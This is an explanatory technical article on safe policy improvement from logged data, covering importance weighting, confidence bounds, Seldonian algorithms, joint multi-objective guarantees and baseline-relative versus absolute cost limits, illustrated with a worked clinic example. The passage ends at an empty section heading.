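# Safe policy improvement with simultaneous guarantees on reward and constraint cost

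## Logged data, off-policy estimates and certificates for a single reward

Safe policy improvement is the machine learning problem of using records of how an existing decision rule performed to compute a new rule that will, with high probability, do no worse. The records might come from a hospital ward where doctors choose drug doses, or from a website where software selects the advertisements. Testing a new rule in such settings can be expensive or dangerous, so the evidence for it has to come from the records alone. Simão (2023) argues in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the comparison with the existing rule matters in practice because a decision maker who cannot expect an improvement will prefer to keep that rule.

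Most real applications have several goals at once, typically to preserve a benefit and limit one or more harms, but the basic tools are easier to follow with a single reward. These tools come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose outcomes are uncertain.

### Decisions, rewards and the log

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. On a hospital ward, the state could be a patient's latest measurements, the action could be a dose, and the reward could be 1 if the patient recovers.

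A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its record is a trajectory. The discount factor shrinks rewards that arrive late: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps from now counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73. The return of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that it earns over an episode on average:

ρ(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

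A cost is a quantity to keep low, such as side effects or money spent. It can be treated mathematically as a reward with the sign reversed, as Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) note in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions to the model, each with an upper limit on its expected total. The task is to find the policy with the highest return among those that stay within every limit.

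The baseline policy π_b is the existing policy that the new one has to match. In the standard set-up it also produced the data, a fixed log of trajectories listing states, actions and rewards. Importance weighting, the method described next, requires the probabilities with which the baseline chose its actions. Software can record these, but a doctor does not write down how likely she was to prescribe a drug. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, proved for finite problems that algorithms that take the baseline as an input can use action frequencies counted from the log instead, though with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

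### Estimating a policy that nobody has run

Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered under one policy to estimate how another would perform. A case with one decision per patient is enough to illustrate its main technique, importance weighting.

A clinic has two treatments, A and B. The baseline policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the new policy reverses these probabilities. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

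| Treatment | Baseline probability | New policy's probability | Weight | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.7 |

The clinic has only the log and does not know the success rates. The plain average of the logged outcomes estimates the baseline's value, which is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54. To estimate the new policy's value, the clinic weights each patient's outcome by the new policy's probability of choosing the treatment that the patient received, divided by the baseline's probability of choosing it.

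Suppose that 1,000 patients split exactly as the probabilities predict. Treatment succeeds for 400 of the 800 patients on A, which contributes 400 × 0.25 = 100, and for 140 of the 200 on B, which contributes 140 × 4 = 560. Dividing the total of 660 by 1,000 patients gives 0.66, the success rate the new policy would achieve (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7). The new policy would assign B four times as often as the log does, so each B patient counts four times.

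This also makes the estimate noisy. With only 100 patients, the expected result is 40 successes on A and 14 on B, which again gives an estimate of 0.66. If B has 10 successes instead of 14, the estimate falls to 0.50, and the better policy looks worse than the baseline. Ten or fewer successes on B occur in about 16% of logs of that size. A single weighted outcome has a variance of about 1.83, compared with 0.22 for the outcome of a patient treated under the new policy, so the clinic needs roughly eight times as many patients for the same precision.

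Sequences of decisions make the problem far worse, since the weight of a trajectory is the product of the ratios at every step. Twenty steps with a ratio of 4 at each would give a weight above a trillion. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, measured the effect using 20-step episodes of a simplified mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. The largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion. The largest in 100,000 simulated episodes was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

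Weighting cannot correct for an action that the baseline never takes, because the log has no outcomes to weight. The estimate therefore omits any reward the action would have earned. If rewards are never negative, this makes the estimate too low, which errs on the safe side. Harm counted as a positive number is also underestimated, which is dangerous because the policy looks less harmful than it is.

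### From an estimate to a bound

An estimate of 0.66 is a poor reason to change treatment if luck could easily have produced it. The clinic needs a number that the true value very probably exceeds, in other words a one-sided lower confidence bound. Hoeffding's inequality supplies one under weak assumptions. Take n independent outcomes X₁, …, Xₙ that all lie between 0 and b and share the same mean μ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

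μ ≥ (average of the Xᵢ) − b · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

In the clinic, b is 4 because a success on B counts as 4. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 patients, the amount to subtract is 4 × 0.0387, or about 0.155. If the estimate is 0.66, the bound is 0.505. This is below the baseline's 0.54, so the evidence is not enough, even though the new policy really is better. With 2,000 patients, the amount to subtract falls to 0.109 and the bound rises to 0.551, which is above the baseline. The bound reaches the baseline at about 1,665 patients, if the estimate stays at 0.66 and the clinic knows the baseline's value exactly.

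The failure probability δ limits how often the bound exceeds the new policy's true value. The true value is fixed, but the bound varies with the data in the log. If the clinic could gather many logs of the same size and compute a bound from each, at most 5% of those bounds would be above the true value. δ does not measure the chance that a patient comes to harm, or how far the true value falls below the bound when the bound fails.

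The margin in Hoeffding's inequality scales with the largest possible outcome b, so the bound is useless when the weights can be huge. On the mountain-car data, it gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that cannot be negative. Thomas and colleagues instead capped every weighted return at a threshold c. Capping cannot raise the mean, so a valid lower bound for the capped returns is also valid for the original ones. They chose the threshold using a twentieth of the data, then computed the bound on the rest with an inequality that also accounts for the sample variance. This gave a lower bound of 0.154. The average was 0.191, which left little room for a tighter bound.

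### Safe policy improvement for one reward

With these pieces the guarantee fits on one line. Simão and colleagues state it for a policy π that an algorithm has computed from the log:

Pr( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The slack ζ is how far below the baseline the guarantee allows a policy to fall. In the clinic, a slack of 0.02 would allow a policy with a success rate of 0.52. An algorithm that always returns the baseline meets the guarantee, so the guarantee alone is easy to meet, and the interesting question is how much improvement an algorithm can find while keeping it. The sense of "safe" is also narrow, because a policy that treats patients badly passes if the baseline treats them equally badly. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, call safety an overloaded term in reinforcement learning and restrict it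 to uncertainty about the environment's parameters.

The baseline's return is usually uncertain too. A common test compares a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's return with an optimistic estimate of the baseline's. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, objected that this is needlessly strict. Both policies will run in the same environment, but the test evaluates the new policy in its worst plausible environment and the baseline in its best. When the uncertainty is large, the baseline can fail this test even when it is compared with itself.

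Meeting this strict standard takes many patients in the clinic example. If the clinic bounds the two success rates separately with Hoeffding's inequality, allowing each bound half of δ = 0.05, it needs about 3,200 patients before the new policy's lower bound exceeds the baseline's upper bound. It needs only about 1,460 if it bounds the difference directly, by giving each patient the score (weight − 1) × outcome. The mean of this score is the improvement of 0.12.

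Petrik and colleagues built their method on this difference. They start with an estimated model of the environment and, for every state and action, a limit on how wrong the estimated transition probabilities can be. Those limits define a set Ξ of plausible environments ξ. The method looks for the policy whose improvement over the baseline is largest in the least favourable of them:

max over π of min over ξ in Ξ of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ) ]

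The baseline scores zero here, so the best policy scores at least zero and is no worse than the baseline if the true environment lies in Ξ. This policy can depart from the baseline in states where the model is accurate and follow it elsewhere, whereas a test that accepts or rejects whole policies would discard the good changes along with the doubtful ones.

Sometimes the best solution is to randomise. In one of their examples, a first action gains 1 over the baseline in one plausible environment and nothing in the other, and a second action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees any gain, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected gain of one half.

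The drawback is that the problem is NP-hard, as Petrik and colleagues proved, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Their practical algorithm assumes that the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly from the log, which is roughly right when the baseline produced plenty of data. Baseline bootstrapping, a later family of methods that copies the baseline wherever data are scarce, keeps the state-by-state idea but is practical to compute.

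### Candidate, test, or no solution found

The other line of work keeps the accept-or-reject test and controls its error rate. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user choose a performance floor and a probability δ, and its algorithm returns a policy whose performance is below the floor with probability at most δ. Setting the floor to the baseline's return gives the guarantee above with zero slack.

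Searching for a policy and testing it on the same data can raise the probability of failure above δ. Each test has a chance of up to δ of passing a bad policy, so an algorithm that tests two policies and returns whichever passes can fail with probability 2δ. With twenty bad policies and independent tests at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%, and a realistic search covers far more than twenty. Thomas and colleagues therefore split the log. The algorithm uses one part, a fifth of the trajectories in their case, to choose a single candidate policy, then computes the candidate's lower bound once on the other four fifths. If the bound reaches the floor, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found" and the baseline stays in use.

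Suppose the clinic has 2,500 records and uses 500 to find the new policy and 2,000 to test it. If the policy's estimate is 0.66, its lower bound is 0.551 and it passes. With 1,250 records, only 1,000 are left for the test. The same estimate then gives a lower bound of 0.505, and the outcome is "no solution found" even though the policy would have helped.

The best way to divide the data between the search and the test is unsettled. The tutorial code in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 40% for the search and 60% for the test, a split it describes as arbitrary. *SNPL* (2025) uses the entire dataset for both and still gives high-confidence guarantees. It relies on algorithmic stability, which is roughly a limit on how much any one record can change the chosen policy.

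In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the pattern from one reward to almost any behaviour that a user can measure. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a solution behaves undesirably, and a δ. The algorithm a, given data D, must satisfy

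Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the data are the only source of randomness. If g is the baseline's return minus the new policy's return, this is safe policy improvement again. "No solution found" has to count as an acceptable output, because a user may ask for the impossible, or for great confidence from very little data. Demanding certainty would be no better: UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the framework, points out that such an algorithm could never act.

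Many implementations replace Hoeffding's inequality with Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed. In the clinic, this reduces the number of patients needed from 1,665 to about 345. But the assumption is false for finite samples, and Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that depend on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. Even a fully Seldonian algorithm assumes that the environment stays the same. Thomas and colleagues warned in 2015 that if it changes between data collection and release, the guarantee is only approximate.

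The 2019 paper tested a quasi-Seldonian algorithm on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy sets the insulin dose before a meal, and the constraint is that low blood sugar must not become more common. The comparison algorithm only penalised low blood sugar in its reward, and it often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common. The constrained algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could find improvements from one to five months of data. This is an experimental result from one simulator, because the algorithm relies on a t-test whose assumption prevents the theorem's guarantee from fully applying.

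The penalty failed even though it pushed in the right direction, which is why Thomas and colleagues consider the earlier single-reward methods too restricted. Those methods guard only against a fall in the main objective, but a policy can raise that objective while making something else worse. The Seldonian formulation allows several constraints, each with its own δ. A guarantee that all the constraints hold together with a single probability is stronger, and Satija and colleagues required it of policies judged on several rewards and costs.

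## What it means to be no worse on every objective

Satija and colleagues consider a system with d objectives. Write ρₖ(π) for the expected return of policy π on objective k, with each cost entered as a negative reward so that higher is always better. Given a log D, they call a policy admissible if

Pr( ρₖ(π) − ρₖ(π_b) > −ζ for every k from 1 to d | D ) > 1 − δ

The formula means that, with probability greater than 1 − δ given the data, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline on every objective. It adds "for every k" and "given D" to the single-reward guarantee, and both additions affect what a user can conclude.

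### One probability for all objectives

The words "for every k" are inside the probability, so the guarantee covers all objectives jointly. If a hospital instead had separate guarantees for recovery and side effects, each with a 5% failure probability, the chance that the new policy is worse on at least one could be as high as 10%, judging from these guarantees alone. With ten objectives, it could be 50%. The joint guarantee limits this combined chance to δ, which designers often achieve by giving each objective a share of δ. *SNPL* equivalently requires the probability that any protected outcome falls short to be at most a chosen level.

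A single ζ for all objectives makes sense only if their scales are comparable. Satija and colleagues assume all the rewards have the same bounds. A user who measures one objective in deaths and another in dollars would have to rescale them or set a separate ζ for each.

### Why a weighted sum fails

Satija and colleagues reject the simpler approach of applying the single-reward guarantee to a weighted sum of the objectives, because a large gain on one objective can hide a loss on another.

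In the clinic example, a policy can improve a combined score while causing more side effects. A succeeds for 0.5 of patients and B for 0.7. Suppose A causes side effects at a rate of 0.05 and B at 0.10. The baseline then has a success rate of 0.54 and a side-effect rate of 0.06. The reversed policy, which gives B with probability 0.8, raises these rates to 0.66 and 0.09. If the clinic scores a policy by its success rate minus its side-effect rate, the score rises from 0.48 to 0.57. With enough data, the reversed policy would pass a test on that score even though it raises the side-effect rate by 50%.

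Giving side effects more weight does not solve the problem. The reversed policy gains 12 percentage points of success but adds 3 points of side effects, so it scores above the baseline, despite the extra harm, whenever one side effect counts for fewer than four successes. With a weight above four, a policy that never gives B scores above the baseline, even though it cuts success from 0.54 to 0.50. At exactly four, every policy ties.

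### Where both objectives can improve

With zero slack, only the baseline policy is within the joint limits in this clinic. Giving B more often raises both success and side effects, and giving it less often lowers both. More data would not help, because the trade-off comes from the treatments.

Suppose, though, that the records distinguish two equally large groups of patients. Each treatment's success rate is the same in both groups, and so is A's side-effect rate. B's side-effect rate is 0.05 in the first group and 0.15 in the second, still averaging 0.10. B is therefore the better treatment in the first group.

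| Policy | Probability of B, first group | Probability of B, second group | Success | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Reversed for everyone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Reversed for the first group only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Always B for the first group | 1 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Always B for the first group, never for the second | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

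The last three policies are what welfare economics calls Pareto improvements on the baseline, meaning that they Pareto-dominate it. Under the definition in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), one policy Pareto-dominates another if it is worse on no objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, but a Pareto-optimal policy need not improve on the baseline. Before the clinic told the groups apart, every policy was Pareto-optimal, including the one that reverses the probabilities for everyone, which was not an improvement in the joint sense.

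Joint improvement therefore requires a change that avoids a trade-off in the total, though there may still be one within each group. If B's side-effect rates were 0.08 and 0.12, B would cause more side effects than A in both groups, but the increase would be smaller in the first. Giving B with probability 0.6 to the first group and never to the second would then raise overall success to 0.56 and reduce side effects slightly, to 0.059. The second group's success rate would fall from 0.54 to 0.50, a loss that is not visible in the overall average.

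Every added objective leaves less room for improvement. With the earlier side-effect rates of 0.05 and 0.15, if B is also more expensive and the clinic may not spend more than it does now, the clinic cannot use more B in total. It can only move B from the second group to the first. Giving B with probability 0.4 to the first group and never to the second keeps success at 0.54 and spending unchanged, and cuts side effects to 0.05.

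### What the weights are for

Satija and colleagues do keep user weights, written λₖ, but only for choosing among admissible policies:

max over admissible π of λ₁ρ₁(π) + … + λ_dρ_d(π)

If the clinic knew all the rates exactly and allowed no slack, it would choose between the policies in the last two rows of the table. It would pick the one with success of 0.62 if a side effect counted for less than two successes, and the one with side effects of 0.05 if a side effect counted for more than that. A badly chosen weight can therefore lose the clinic some benefit, but it cannot make the reversed policy admissible. Satija and colleagues want this protection because users make mistakes when specifying what they want, and this scheme lets users experiment with weights at limited risk.

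*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes fixed weights as natural when the objectives are quantities of goods with market prices. When preferences are hard to state, the guide recommends computing a set of policies for the user to choose from. It also suggests that patients would probably object to a random selection of medicines. This counts against the policy with success of 0.62, which still randomises in the second group.

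### No worse, and by how much

The guarantee requires only that the new policy is not worse by ζ or more. Statisticians distinguish this from a claim of improvement, as *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) does for product trials at Spotify. A superiority test is used to find evidence that a metric has risen, and a non-inferiority test to find evidence that it has not fallen by more than a set margin, which plays the same role as ζ. A change that has no effect on a metric is therefore non-inferior but not superior. In the paper's example, a change meant to increase the minutes of music played must also pass a non-inferiority test on podcast minutes, to check that music has not grown at the expense of podcasts.

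Without some slack, a policy that only matches the baseline on one objective cannot be reliably accepted. Suppose a clinic is considering the policy that reverses the baseline's probabilities for the first group only, and its log of 1,000 patients splits exactly as the baseline's probabilities predict. In the first group, 20 of the 400 patients on A and 5 of the 100 on B have side effects. If the clinic initially treats every possible rate as equally plausible, the probability that the new policy causes no more side effects than the baseline is only about 43%. A bigger log would not reliably push this figure towards 100%, because the true difference is zero and chance alone decides on which side of zero the estimate falls. With a slack of 0.02, the probability that both objectives are within the limits is about 98%, so the policy is admissible at δ = 0.05. A clinic that insists on zero slack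 needs a policy that beats the baseline by some margin on both objectives, such as the one in the last row of the table.

Slack also means that an admissible policy is not always a Pareto improvement. At ζ = 0.02, a policy with success of 0.53 and side effects of 0.07 is within the limits, although it is worse than the baseline on both.

### Given this log, or over many logs

The figures of 43% and 98% are Bayesian probabilities. As Petrik and Russell (2019) explain in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, a Bayesian treats the environment as random and the log as fixed, while a frequentist does the reverse. Each figure is therefore the share of the side-effect and success rates the clinic might really have, weighted by their plausibility given this one log, for which the new policy is acceptable. The clinic's Hoeffding bound and the Seldonian guarantee are frequentist, so they concern how often the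 procedure would fail over many logs.

A hospital with only one log to act on would probably want the Bayesian guarantee. That guarantee requires a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which environments are plausible, and a poor prior can make the 98% wrong. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, note that the prior can be as simple as a separate distribution for each state and action. They consider hierarchical models more practical because these use data from some states to inform estimates for others, which helps when the log is small. Frequentist guarantees need no prior but can need a lot of data. For the standard Hoeffding-based method, Petrik and Russell found that the log has to grow roughly with the square of the number of states to keep the same confidence.

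In practice the two readings get mixed. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) states the single-reward guarantee as a probability over environments given the data, and describes its bounds as Bayesian. Satija and colleagues do the same, but the error limits in their method come from Hoeffding's inequality, and Petrik and Russell present guarantees of that kind as frequentist. The formula suggests that δ is a statement about the log in hand, but it is not clear that a user may read it that way. A well-stated guarantee also does not prove that an algorithm meets it. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the claim of provable safety does not hold for Soft-SPIBB, the method that Satija and colleagues extended.

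### Averages and single outcomes

Each ρₖ is an expected value, an average over all the episodes that a policy might produce. The people affected may care instead about the outcome of a single episode. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* gives the example of medical treatment, where a patient benefits from his own outcome and not from the average.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that a policy can have a better average on every objective and still be worth nothing to the user. One policy earns an average of 1.5 per step on each of two objectives and another earns 1 on each, yet the first has zero value to the user in every episode. This can happen if a coin toss for each episode decides which objective earns 3 per step while the other earns nothing, and the user needs some of both. To account for this, *It's a matter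 of timescale* (2026) defines a criterion that applies the user's utility function to the complete result of each episode before averaging.

The same thing can happen in the clinic. Suppose that a third treatment, C, has the same rates as A, 0.5 for success and 0.05 for side effects, but A causes side effects only in patients it fails to cure, while C causes them only in patients it cures. Switching from A to C leaves both averages unchanged, so it satisfies the joint guarantee even if the clinic knows the rates exactly. But the share of patients who recover without side effects falls from 0.50 to 0.45. The clinic can prevent this by adding "recovered without side effects" as a third objective, but it has to think of that objective in advance.

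### A low failure rate can mean that nothing changed

As with a single reward, returning the baseline always satisfies the guarantee, so the optimisation problem that Satija and colleagues set always has a solution. But this also means an algorithm can have a low failure rate without improving on the baseline, so they report the failure rate together with the average improvement.

An algorithm can have an acceptable failure rate even if many of the changes it recommends do harm. For example, an algorithm that returns the baseline for 90 out of 100 logs, a better policy for 5 and a harmful one for 5 has a failure rate of 5%. This satisfies δ = 0.05, but half of the changes it recommends do harm. *SNPL* therefore measures the error rate only among policies that differ from the baseline. It also reports how often the algorithm finds such a policy and how much the main outcome improves. Its experiment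 used data from a trial of text messages at a technology company, with 2,949 candidate policies. The new method and a standard correction for testing every candidate both had an error rate of zero at every sample size, so the useful comparison was how often each method found a policy that it could certify. On this measure, the new method improved on standard approaches by up to 300%.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an early account of the Seldonian framework, likewise plots how often each algorithm made low blood sugar more common in simulated diabetes patients and how often it changed their treatment at all. The second plot shows that the Seldonian algorithm sometimes changed the treatment, so it wasn't safe merely because it always kept the old one.

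Satija and colleagues tested their methods on simulated grids where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding several kinds of pit, with each kind counted as a separate objective. With up to 17 objectives, their baseline-bootstrapping method could improve on the baseline while keeping failures below δ. With more than 17, both this method and their test-based one became very conservative, and returning the baseline became the best choice.

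## Cost limits set by the baseline and cost limits set in advance

The joint guarantee compares every objective with the baseline, but laws and clinical standards usually take another form. A regulator might require that a treatment cause side effects in at most 9% of patients, whatever doctors achieve now. If C(π) is the expected cost of policy π, and c is a number that somebody fixed in advance, the two kinds of limit are

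absolute: C(π) ≤ c

baseline-relative: C(π) ≤ C(π_b) + ζ

A relative limit can also be proportional. *SNPL* requires every protected outcome to keep at least a set share of its baseline value:

V(π) ≥ (1 + w) · V(π_b), with w ≤ 0

Here V is a policy's average outcome. With w = −0.1, the outcome can fall by up to a tenth, and with w = 0, it cannot fall at all. The text-message experiment set w = 0 for user retention and let the cost of sending messages rise by up to 50%.

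A proportional allowance spares the user from choosing a separate slack for each unit of measurement, but its effect depends on where zero lies. In the clinic, a 50% allowance on side effects raises the limit from 0.06 to 0.09. The same allowance on the share of patients without side effects would let that share fall from 0.94 to 0.47. If the cost is entered as a negative reward, the formula turns the baseline's −0.06 into a minimum of −0.03, which halves the permitted harm instead of raising it. *SNPL* keeps outcomes between 0 and 1 and uses upper bounds for costs. Learned harm scores often have no natural zero, so a percentage allowance on them means little.

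### What each kind of limit can certify

A relative limit doesn't require the user to supply a number. Satija and colleagues consider this a major advantage, since constrained Markov decision processes assume that the right thresholds are known in advance. Doctors may be unable to say what rate of side effects is tolerable, but they know that they have tolerated the present one. If years of use have persuaded them that the present treatment is acceptable, they have much of the same reason to accept a policy that is no worse on the same measures. The baseline always meets a relative limit unless the limit is set below the baseline's own cost, for example at 75% of it.

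A certificate that only compares a new policy's cost with the baseline's can permit high costs if the baseline's cost is high, as the grid experiments of Satija and colleagues illustrate. They computed an optimal policy under an absolute limit of two time steps in the pits, then built baselines by mixing that policy with random movement, in some cases giving the optimal policy a weight of only 10%. They judged failures relative to the baseline rather than the two-step limit, so a policy that spent ten steps in the pits would count as safe if the baseline spent eleven. The two-step limit would reject both policies, and it would not change when a new policy replaced the baseline.

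In the clinic without patient groups, a policy that gives B with probability q has a side-effect rate of 0.05 + 0.05q and a success rate of 0.5 + 0.2q. The choice of cost limit therefore determines how often the clinic can give B.

| Limit on side effects | Highest rate allowed | Largest q | Success at that q |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the baseline | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| At most 50% above the baseline | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
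| Absolute limit of 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Absolute limit of 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

In the last row, the baseline breaks the limit, and every policy that meets the limit has a success rate below the baseline's 0.54. A clinic that also requires a success rate at least as high as the baseline's therefore has no admissible policy. The result is "no solution found", and the clinic keeps using the baseline even though it breaks the limit. Under an absolute limit, falling back on the baseline is safe only if the baseline meets that limit.

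### Why a relative limit can need less data

Estimates of two policies from the same log share some of their luck. If the patients in the log happened to be unusually healthy, both side-effect rates look too low, and part of the error cancels when the clinic subtracts one from the other. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, apply this to recommender systems, where a company wants to know how much a new policy would improve on the one in production. The variance of the difference is

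Var(new − baseline) = Var(new) + Var(baseline) − 2 · Cov(new, baseline)

Suppose that the cost estimates for the new policy and the baseline both have variance σ² and that their correlation is κ. Their covariance is then κσ², and their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − κ), which is 0.2σ² at κ = 0.9. An absolute limit depends only on the new policy's estimate, which has variance σ². The number of records needed for a given margin of error is proportional to the variance, so at κ = 0.9 the relative limit needs about a fifth as many records as the absolute limit. At κ = 0.5, both limits need the same number. When the two variances differ, the difference is easier to estimate than the new policy's cost if the variance of the baseline's estimate is less than twice the covariance.

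If the clinic raises the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.25, one patient's weighted side-effect outcome has a variance of 0.0625 under the new policy, but the paired difference has a variance of only 0.0014, about a forty-fifth as large. The smaller variance helps most when the limit includes some slack. With no slack, small steps are no easier to certify than big ones, because halving the step halves both the expected gain and the noise.

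Jeunen and Ustimenko repeated their simulations 1,000 times and found that paired estimates gave tighter intervals and detected real differences more often. In their live tests on a short-video platform, a policy trained to maximise a lower bound on the difference raised the reward it was trained on by between 0.14% and 0.32%, compared with 0.04% to 0.27% for a policy trained on an ordinary lower bound. These ranges overlap and come from separate tests with different numbers of users, so the simulations are the better evidence. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) also uses pairing to evaluate AI agents, subtracting the two policies' contributions trajectory by trajectory before computing the variance.

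### When the advantage disappears

Pairing helps much less when the policies differ widely. For the policy that reverses the clinic's probabilities, the variance is 0.314 for the new policy alone and 0.202 for the difference between the two policies, so the relative limit still needs about 64% as many records as a limit set in advance.

The reason is easiest to see for a yes-or-no outcome in a log that the baseline produced. If the outcome's rate is p_b under the baseline and p under the new policy, the covariance for one record works out at p(1 − p_b), and pairing reduces the variance by

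(1 − p_b)(2p − p_b)

The importance weights do not appear in this expression. As the new policy diverges from the baseline, the weights increase the new policy's variance without limit, while the reduction can never exceed 2. The reduction can therefore become negligible over a long sequence of decisions. The expression is negative if the new policy's rate is less than half the baseline's, so a policy that cut the rate of side effects from 0.06 to 0.02 would be slightly easier to test against an absolute limit at the same margin of error.

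The baseline can differ from the policy that produced the log. In the *SNPL* experiment, the data came from a randomised trial, and the baseline was to give everybody the same treatment. Suppose that a clinic assigns A and B with equal probability, its baseline is always A and the new policy is always B. Each patient's record then gives information about only one of the two policies. The variance is 0.19 for B's side-effect rate alone and about 0.30 for the difference between B's rate and A's, so a limit set by the baseline needs 57% more data than one set in advance.

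Policies that are almost identical cause a different difficulty. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) proves that its interval for a difference is valid in large samples, but the proof requires the variance of the difference to be bounded away from zero. The variance is zero for two identical policies, so the usual normal approximation does not apply.

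### From a relative certificate to an absolute one

A relative certificate becomes an absolute one when the user adds an upper bound on the baseline's own cost. Suppose that C(π) ≤ C(π_b) + ζ holds with probability at least 1 − δ₁, and C(π_b) ≤ U with probability at least 1 − δ₂. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂,

C(π) ≤ U + ζ

If U + ζ is at most c, the policy meets the absolute limit. Satija and colleagues describe this extension in a remark on constrained reinforcement learning. They suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to bound the baseline's cost, and returning "no solution found" when the limit is too strict to guarantee.

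Suppose the clinic's log has 2,000 patients, of whom 120 had side effects, and its relative certificate has a slack of 0.01. With δ₂ = 0.025, Hoeffding's inequality gives U = 0.090. Adding the slack gives 0.100, which is above the regulator's limit of 0.09, so the answer is "no solution found". An exact binomial bound, which uses the fact that each patient either has side effects or does not, gives a U of about 0.071. The total is then 0.081, and the policy passes. So "no solution found" can result from a loose inequality as well as from too little data.

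If the baseline's true cost is above c, showing that the new policy's cost is no higher than the baseline's does not show that it meets the limit, however much data is available. With a baseline rate of 0.06 and a limit of 0.055, the clinic would have to certify a reduction of at least 0.005, plus a margin for any remaining uncertainty about the baseline rate. If it cannot certify such a reduction for any policy, it has to report "no solution found".

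Converting a bound relative to the baseline into a bound on the new policy's cost can also lose precision. The standard deviation of the new policy's cost estimate is at most the sum of the standard deviations of the difference and baseline estimates, so bounding the new policy's cost directly is at least as good with the same type of bound. Conversion is useful when a method produces only comparisons, as baseline bootstrapping does, or when older records give a precise estimate of the baseline's cost. Conversion also works in the other direction, since a policy with a certified cost of at most c meets a relative limit if a lower bound on the baseline's cost, plus the slack, is at least c.

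### The baseline's measured average is not its true value

The remark on constrained reinforcement learning allows for error in the baseline's estimated value, but the test-based method in the same paper does not. It accepts a candidate policy if, on every objective, the candidate's lower confidence bound is at least the baseline's average return in the data. The proof treats that average as the baseline's true return. If the average is too low by chance, a policy that is worse than the baseline can pass. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) also compares a candidate's lower bound with a point estimate for the current policy, and concludes that high confidence in the improvement "can be guaranteed".

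How much harm the error does depends on where the average comes from. Suppose a candidate is only slightly worse than the baseline, and the test uses a normal approximation with δ = 0.05. If the estimates for the candidate and the baseline come from separate records and have equal variances, the candidate passes about 12% of the time. If both estimates come from one log that the baseline produced, their errors are usually correlated strongly enough to more than compensate, and the candidate passes less than 5% of the time. The exception is a candidate whose returns have less than half the variance of the baseline's. For example, suppose the baseline gives half the patients a treatment worth slightly less than 0.5 to everyone, and the other half a treatment worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. A candidate that gives everyone the first treatment would pass about 9% of the time. The gap in the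 proof is therefore compatible with the low failure rates that Satija and colleagues measured, but those measurements do not close it.

The remedies are the two that the clinic compared earlier, and *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) describes both: separate bounds for the two policies, or a single bound on their difference. *SNPL* bounds the difference. For each record, it subtracts (1 + w) times the baseline's weighted outcome from the new policy's weighted outcome. If these differences have average D, standard deviation s and range R over n records, the lower bound is

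D − s · √(2L/n) − 3RL/n, where L = ln(3m/2δ)

and m is the number of combinations of policy and outcome under test. The policy meets the limits if this bound is above zero for every protected outcome. Because the margin depends mainly on s, the bound benefits from pairing, and the baseline's average no longer passes for its true value.

A related error arises when the baseline's action probabilities are estimated. Simão and colleagues split the improvement over the true baseline into the improvement over the estimated baseline and the difference between the two baselines, then bound each part.

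### Starting from a policy assumed to be safe

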